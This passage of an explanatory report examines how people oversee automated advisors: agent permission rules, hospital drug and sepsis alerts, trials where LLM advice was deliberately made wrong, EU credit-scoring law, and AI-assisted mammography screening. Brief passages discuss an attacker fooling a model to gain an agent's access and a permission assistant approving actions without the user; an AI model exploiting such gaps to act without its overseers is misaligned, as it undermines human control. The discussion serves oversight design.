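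Rules also tend to become too broad with use. Each refusal interrupts somebody's work, and the quickest fix is to permit more, as developers do when they let coding agents run whole families of commands. Everyday users can also struggle to write precise rules. An engine that applies its rules consistently offers little protection if they permit almost everything, and a fallible model that noticed unusual requests might prevent more harm.

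Designers can use a model's judgment without letting it create permissions. In Cedar and Dogwood, a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, so a learned score inside a forbid rule can only take access away. An attacker who fools the model gets no more access than the other rules already permit. The same score inside a permit rule can grant access that no other rule would. Janus, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, sends requests that its fixed rules have not approved to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. This interrupts the user less often, but when the assistant approves a request without asking, it alone decides that the agent may act.

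## Hospital alerts: the model advises and the clinician decides

Hospitals have used computers as advisors for decades, most often to check prescriptions. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and test results. If it finds a conflict, it interrupts the order with a message. Messages about drug interactions describe the possible harm and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping one of the drugs, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*.

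The doctor can change or cancel the order, or override the alert. Many systems prompt the doctor to select a reason from a menu or type one in. A pharmacist then reviews the order before dispensing the drug, and may see another alert. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* describes Canadian hospital records in which pharmacists saw more of the medication alerts than any other group.

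Most of these alerts come from fixed rules in a drug database rather than a learned model. They still provide useful evidence about advisors because a person makes the decision on every order and the computer records each response to an alert.

### How often clinicians override alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered medication alerts of all kinds and found override rates between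 46.2% and 96.2%.

Some hospitals are at or above the top of these ranges. In the Canadian records, clinicians overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed drugs in two Saudi hospitals, and clinicians overrode 95% of those alerts. Inpatient orders there produced more than three alerts per drug.

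The override rate can be much lower for a specific, unfamiliar warning. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had used such a painkiller before, but only 4% otherwise. They apparently treated earlier use as a sign of safety, which is reasonable for an occasional dose but less so for long-term use.

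### Which overrides cause harm

A high override rate may only mean that most alerts are false alarms, so researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to judge a sample of overrides against guidelines and the patient's chart. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these judges considered 63% to 100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, and 0% to 95% of interaction alert overrides. Some of this spread probably comes from differing standards. For example, "will monitor" is one of the most common override reasons, but it justifies an override only if somebody then does the monitoring.

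In an intensive-care study from the same review, actual or potential adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 overrides judged inappropriate, but only 2.7 of every 100 judged appropriate. Clinicians overrode 92% of interaction alerts, and 82% of those overrides were judged appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, then, clinicians accepted 8 and wrongly overrode about 17. Even if all 8 accepted alerts were correct, clinicians rejected about two-thirds of the alerts they should have followed.

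### What happens when hospitals cut alerts

One remedy is to show fewer alerts. Nine Dutch intensive care units tried this in 2018 and 2019, switching in random order to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Under the new system, clinicians gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, after adjustment for differences between patients. Only five of the units had interaction alerts beforehand, so the result combines the effect of removing unimportant alerts in those five with the effect of introducing alerts in the other four.

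Reducing the number of alerts does not guarantee that clinicians will give the rest more attention. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, and clinicians there still accepted only 40% of the remaining ones. The 2024 review also found high override rates after hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

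A learned model can also flag questionable prescriptions. Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses one called MedAware. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, it generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The second figure almost certainly means changes per alert, since otherwise fewer than one in 800 of the old alerts could have led to a change. If so, MedAware prompted only about a twelfth as many changes in total. Many of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but these figures don't show how many dangerous orders the model missed that the old rules would have caught. At two medical centers in Boston, the existing system would not have generated 68% of MedAware's alerts, which is a reason to consider using both.

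Hospitals can also make some alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, while its warnings stopped 54% and its reminders 1%. The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the alert's strictness may not explain the whole difference. A mandatory alert is close to a final decider that can only refuse, so its false alarms do more harm.

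The evidence that alerts change prescribing is stronger than the evidence that they improve health. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing, but their effect on harmful interactions was uncertain (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies and better patient outcomes in seven of the ten that measured them. These results are more favorable, but the review included more kinds of alert and weaker study designs, and counting favorable studies gives small studies the same weight as large ones.

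### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals use learned models as advisors to detect sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment can save lives, so an alert is most useful if it comes before clinicians recognize the condition. Epic Systems, a major supplier of hospital record software, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model repeatedly calculates a risk score for each patient, and a score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert.

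In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. It flagged 18% of the hospitalizations but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 7% of the sepsis patients had both triggered an alert and not received timely antibiotics, so the alert could have improved care for few of them.

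Other hospitals got very different results. Researchers often evaluate such models by AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Outside tests of Epic's first version found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One likely problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a high score could simply mean a doctor had already started treatment.

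In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems.

| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
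| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false alarms, in large part because sepsis is uncommon. MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, had a false positive rate of 4%, compared with 17% at Michigan. Yet only 20% of its flags were correct, compared with 13% at Michigan, because sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth.

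These figures count each patient once, but scores update every 15 minutes. If clinicians evaluated the patient after every high score, they would need 21 to 35 evaluations to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Wong and colleagues also excluded from the 60% detection rate people who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there. The definition of sepsis also counts only patients for whom clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the evidence that it was right. The overall sepsis rate did not rise after the new model's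 introduction, which suggests that this effect was small.

Better predictions do not necessarily lead to better outcomes. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied patient outcomes with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins University, in a prospective study that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They analyzed 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

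Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compares faster and slower responses to TREWS rather than care with and without it. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet. Patients in a quiet ward might do better anyway, and some confirmations may have recorded a diagnosis the clinician had already made. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but hospital records contain little information about how busy or attentive the staff were.

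A trial that randomly hides some alerts can separate these effects. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran one with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, using Epic's first model and notifying a pharmacist as well. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours for patients whose alerts were visible to staff and 3.0 hours for the others. Even a fairly inaccurate model can apparently speed up treatment when someone is ready to respond, although this was a small trial at one hospital. Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study to measure deaths, so it can't show whether the second version saves lives.

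### When the advice is wrong

Studies of overrides mainly show how clinicians treat advice they reject. To learn how often doctors follow bad advice, researchers have run experiments in which some of the advice is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Since the errors affected only half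 of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points.

The training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show this because both groups received it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial, with 60 doctors, that also enrolled only people with AI training. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to assign it at random.

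Doctors can also agree with a wrong suggestion because they would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 simulated consultations with 13 doctors. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it, and 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but the matches among doctors who couldn't see the suggestion show that much of the agreement did not come from following the AI. Across all consultations, doctors listed a correct diagnosis 74.6% of the time with the AI and 62.3% without it. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the AI.

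Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. When the physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases if one did. Forming a judgment first protected the trainee teachers described earlier, but it was evidently not enough here. However, the researchers did not assign the convincing citations at random, and these citations may have accompanied harder questions.

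The published counts imply that the AI alone answered 87.5% of these questions correctly, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the AI performed worse than the physicians. In it, 228 critical care physicians received difficult cases with advice from a real model, including its natural errors. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

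Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the model's single recommendation would have achieved only 31.8%, but physicians who saw that recommendation reached 56.3%. The improvement over physicians without AI was not statistically significant. Still, both studies fit the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, since the human and model together did better than either alone only where the human alone did better than the model.

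Physicians in the sepsis experiment who saw the model's recommendation chose that exact treatment more often than physicians without AI did (26.8% against 8.0%), and they were not clearly more likely to choose it when it was good. But when the recommendation was poor, they often chose a slightly different amount of fluid or blood-pressure medication, and these adjusted treatments were frequently optimal. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the advice made physicians reconsider the case, but this explanation is tentative because only seven participants wrote that it had done so.

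The format of the advice also mattered. A third of the physicians saw a list of treatments to avoid instead of one recommendation, and they chose an optimal treatment only 42.9% of the time. The model itself did worse in complex cases, where doctors most want help. On past records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but that advantage disappeared when the reasonable treatments varied widely.

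Expertise only partly protects doctors from wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong advice with a convincing explanation reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But in *Augmentation or erosion?*, even very experienced radiologists made many more errors after wrong suggestions.

### Why clinicians ignore some advice and follow other advice

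Prescribing alerts mostly fail because clinicians ignore even the correct ones. The alerts arrive unrequested and in large numbers, they often concern something the clinician already knows, and most are easy to dismiss. In the diagnostic experiments, the more worrying failure was that doctors followed wrong advice. The AI offered a complete answer to a difficult question, and doctors in Pakistan could choose whether to consult it. Citations gave the dermatology physicians a further reason to believe it.

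Both habits are reasonable on average. A clinician who has seen dozens of useless alerts saves time by dismissing the next one, and a doctor whose assistant is usually right does better by accepting its answers. Both habits lead to mistakes in the exceptional cases, which are hard to recognize. This comparison is only suggestive, because the override studies observed real wards while the experiments mostly used written or simulated cases.

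Nearly all of this evidence concerns unintentional errors. Patients seldom have a reason to hide a drug interaction, and sepsis does not adapt to an alert threshold. The planted errors in the Pakistani trial roughly indicate the harm someone could do by tampering with a medical chatbot, although a real attacker might choose errors that are harder to notice.

Removing unimportant alerts should make clinicians take the remaining ones more seriously, but it may also make them more likely to follow a wrong alert or assume that an order without an alert is safe. A hospital that removes alerts therefore needs to check overrides as well as samples of accepted alerts and of orders that triggered no alert.

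## Credit scores in European law: when advice counts as the decision

Hospital staff override most of the drug alerts they see, but a court in Wiesbaden said that German banks refuse the loan in almost every case when an applicant's credit score is low. The score is officially only advice, because the bank decides whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that such advice can itself be the decision.

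### From a refused loan to the EU's highest court

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about consumers' creditworthiness. Its scores estimate how likely a person is to do something in future, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as those others have.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman, OQ, whom a lender turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

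The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### Article 22 and the argument that SCHUFA only gave advice

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU treats the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

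There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

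Because of the word "solely", Article 22 covers final deciders but not genuine advisors. An organisation can therefore avoid the prohibition by putting a person between the model and the outcome. SCHUFA argued that the bank filled this role.

The CJEU disagreed. It applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must affect the person significantly. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The effect on the applicant was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. A score that plays a "determining role" in granting credit is therefore itself a decision.

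The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The applicant would then be unable to get the explanation she has a right to.

This second argument is probably stronger. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law forum, points out that it is less clear that a score is a decision, and that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. The judges had no data on how often banks depart from a score, or why.

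Under the ruling, SCHUFA could continue credit scoring only if one of the three exceptions applied. The only possible basis the Wiesbaden court had found for an exception was a section of Germany's data protection law. The court doubted that this section was enough, because it regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left the question to the Wiesbaden court.

### Two lenders, one score

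The test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides to make, carry out or end a contract. Two lenders might buy the same scores, employ loan officers to sign every decision, and each receive 1,000 applications from people with low scores.

The first lender refuses 980 of them. Its officers have a few minutes per file and see little except the score. The lender draws strongly on the score, so producing the score counts as an automated decision despite the officers' 1,000 signatures. Careful review of applicants with high scores wouldn't change this, because the finding in the SCHUFA case concerned what happens to applicants with low scores.

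The second lender refuses 600 applicants. Its officers read bank statements and ask about gaps in employment, and they lend to 400 people whom the score counted against. The score probably does not play a determining role, so Article 22 would not apply to it. But an applicant among the 600 would lose the special right to an explanation of the score, even if the score decided that applicant's case.

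For situations between these cases, the ruling sets no percentage at which a score's influence becomes strong. It also makes a score's legal status depend on how much the customer relies on it, so the same score can be a decision at one bank and advice at another. The agency that calculates the score may not know how much each bank relies on it.

A high rate of agreement is also limited evidence that officers rely on the score, because careful officers deciding on their own would refuse most low scorers too if those applicants really are poor risks. The first lender could test for reliance by hiding the score from its officers for a random 100 low-scoring applicants. If they still refused 98, the score would be changing very little. If they refused only 60, the score would account for 38 of the usual 98 refusals. The ruling doesn't require such a test, but the test would measure the score's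 influence more directly than the refusal rate does.

### The right to an explanation

In February 2025 the court decided what an explanation must contain. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know the reason. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good.

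The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Disclosing the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The CJEU suggested that it may be appropriate to tell people how far the result would have changed if their data had been different. For example, an applicant who learns that she would have passed with a longer history at her address can check whether the company has the right address.

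Trade secrets no longer justify a flat refusal like the one OQ received. A company that wants to protect a secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The ruling also bars national laws from denying access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake.

### Britain asks whether the human involvement is meaningful

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new articles. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

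The Act also relaxes the prohibition. A British organisation may generally automate significant decisions if it informs people, lets them respond, and provides human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

The first lender would therefore have a simpler choice in Britain. It could openly automate its refusals and provide the safeguards, or it could keep its officers and show that they contribute something to the decision. Signing after a glance at the score would be weak evidence of that contribution. The new wording is right to focus on what the officers contribute, but the lender still has to demonstrate it, and counting signatures or minutes per file will not show whether the officers ever change an outcome for a good reason.

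### The EU's unfinished amendments

The EU may also loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have reworded the article as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

Member states resisted the restructuring of Article 22 more than the change on contracts. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the restructuring. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later compromise text from May, again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its explanatory section keeps the point about contracts. That would make it easier for a lender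 to automate refusals openly under the contract exception.

The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies as the court has interpreted it.

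### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 determines when a person must be available. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates what that person must be able to do. Its Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, as are many systems used in hiring, but those that detect financial fraud are not.

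The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also requires the system to enable them to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when its output is a recommendation for people to act on. Organisations that use such a system have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

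These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, hiring and most other high-risk uses outside regulated products. Parliament approved the postponement in June 2026 as part of a simplification law, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' final approval later that month.

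Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but making overseers aware of it is a modest remedy. Wrong advice misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial despite their AI training. The article does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could give its staff a warning and an override button without learning whether they use the button well.

### Does the person correct the model?

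All these rules, like the US rule that a clinician must review Medicare denials, are based on the assumption that a person can sometimes improve on the model's answer. Whether that is true depends on which recommendations the person overrides.

Suppose a model recommends either approval or refusal and is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer overrides wrong recommendations with probability a and right ones with probability b. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

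e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b.

This is lower than e only if

a/b > (1 − e)/e.

If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one to reduce errors. A reviewer who overrides 20% of both kinds raises the error rate from 10% to 26%. Frequent overrides, like those of the second lender, therefore don't prove that its officers make better decisions than relying on the score alone would produce.

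The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, tested whether professionals override AI recommendations selectively. In the experiment described in its report *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair.

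The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In this experiment, improving the model did more for applicants than relying on a person to correct it.

Interviews and workshops after the experiment help explain this. Participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. Discrimination may also be hard to notice one file at a time, because any one rejected woman may have a weaker application than the man who got the job. The pattern becomes visible only when somebody compares many decisions.

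The experiment compared whole systems, so it doesn't directly measure a and b for individual recommendations. The participants also weren't deciding about real applicants, and a bank that trained its staff to look for a known fault might get better results. Still, they came from the relevant professions, so inexperience is a less likely explanation for the result.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require the human input to be meaningful. Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect.

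He also argues that the policies can do harm even when they don't change any individual decision. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, because the person appears to be a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification to public review before adoption.

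Article 22 can give companies an incentive to add a human reviewer even if the reviewer is ineffective, which is what worries Green. Adding a person to the process may let a company avoid both the prohibition and the duty to explain. The SCHUFA ruling weakens this incentive when the reviewer nearly always follows the score. The British test also weakens it if regulators demand evidence of what the reviewer contributes.

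### Accountability and the right to contest

Defenders of human involvement can reply that it has purposes besides correcting the model. A person can take responsibility for a refusal, give reasons for it, and listen to an applicant whose circumstances the data do not describe, such as someone who missed payments while in hospital. None of this requires the person to be more accurate than the model across all applications.

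This is a good argument for having a person hear challenges, as the safeguards in Article 22 require. That person is better placed than an officer who signs every file, because the applicant brings new information and a specific complaint. The 2025 ruling strengthens the arrangement by helping applicants learn what to complain about. The argument is much weaker for a reviewer who cannot explain the score and has no authority to depart from it, since that person can be blamed for a decision they don't really control.

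Appeals help only people who know they can appeal and have the time to do it, and someone refused a €10 phone contract may just go to another operator. Applicants also won't appeal when a bank approves a loan it should have refused. Individual appeals are a poor way to discover that a model disadvantages women or immigrants in general, because neither the applicant nor the person hearing the appeal sees the other applicants' files. To discover that, somebody has to test the model across many decisions, preferably before a lender starts using it.

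## Breast cancer screening: the model sorts scans for radiologists

Breast cancer screening provides an unusually thorough test of a model across many real decisions. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI, then waited two years to count the cancers each method had missed.

Screening programmes invite women, most of them without symptoms, for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every year or two. Radiologists decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. They find cancer in about five or six of every 1,000 women, so they spend nearly all their reading time on scans of women without cancer.

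### Double reading and the ways to change it

In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides whether to recall the woman, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings, and many countries are short of radiologists.

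A model can act as an advisor, marking suspicious areas on the image while both radiologists still read it. It can also choose how many radiologists read a scan, or replace one of the two. As a filter, it can clear the least suspicious scans without a radiologist. In the designs that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) reviewed, the AI cleared 20% to 70% of scans. Some designs also let the AI recall women with the highest scores.

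The British GEMINI study instead used AI as an extra check. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that radiologists first read every scan without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a scan that the AI had flagged as suspicious, a panel of senior readers looked again, but the AI could not clear a scan itself.

Replacing one of two radiologists with AI also worked well in the prospective Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026).

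### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10.

The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the image on its own and then looked at the areas the program had marked as suspicious. The program also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the flag was obviously a false positive.

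The model decided by itself only whether a second radiologist would read the scan. At least one radiologist read every scan, and only radiologists could clear a woman, recall her, request a new image or refer her case to a consensus meeting. They did not recall every woman whose scan the model flagged as extra high risk. In the interim results, they recalled 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of the 189 had cancer.

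Lång and colleagues published interim results for 39,996 women in the AI group. The program could not score 306 of their scans, which went to standard double reading. The rest divided as follows:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

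Only 7% of women had their scans sent to two radiologists based on the score, but they had 85% of the cancers that screening found. The number of readings, including those at consensus meetings, fell by 44.3%.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one.

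| Full trial | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Recalls rose by 8%, which was not statistically significant, and the false positive rate was almost the same in both groups. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this was not significant either (p = 0.41). The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the researchers narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as they had set out to do.

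Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). Most of the other 65 were probably cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round or that would never have caused harm, but finding them still raises the measured sensitivity.

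Earlier detection can still be valuable. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into surrounding tissue, and about half of these were high-grade. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

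It is also unclear which part of the system produced the gain. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected readers to miss fewer cancers when they knew a scan was high-risk, and to recall fewer healthy women when they knew it was low-risk. The programme would then benefit from the low-prevalence effect, because the second reader sees a group in which one woman in 14 has cancer. The marks on the images may also have helped, and the trial tested all parts of the system together. It also used one AI system and one reading centre, where 15 of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging.

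The Capital Region of Denmark has used AI since November 2021 to decide whether one or two radiologists read each scan, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

### PRAIM: a normal label and a safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every scan. A program called Vara labelled 57% of the scans as normal, and radiologists who used its viewer could see the label before they opened the scan.

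The viewer also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. The radiologist first read these without help. If the radiologist judged the scan normal, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision. Radiologists saw this warning on 2,233 scans and changed their assessment on 1,077 of them (48%), which is far more often than clinicians accept most drug alerts.

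These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed all of these cancers, but that is probably an overestimate, since the other radiologist might have caught some.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

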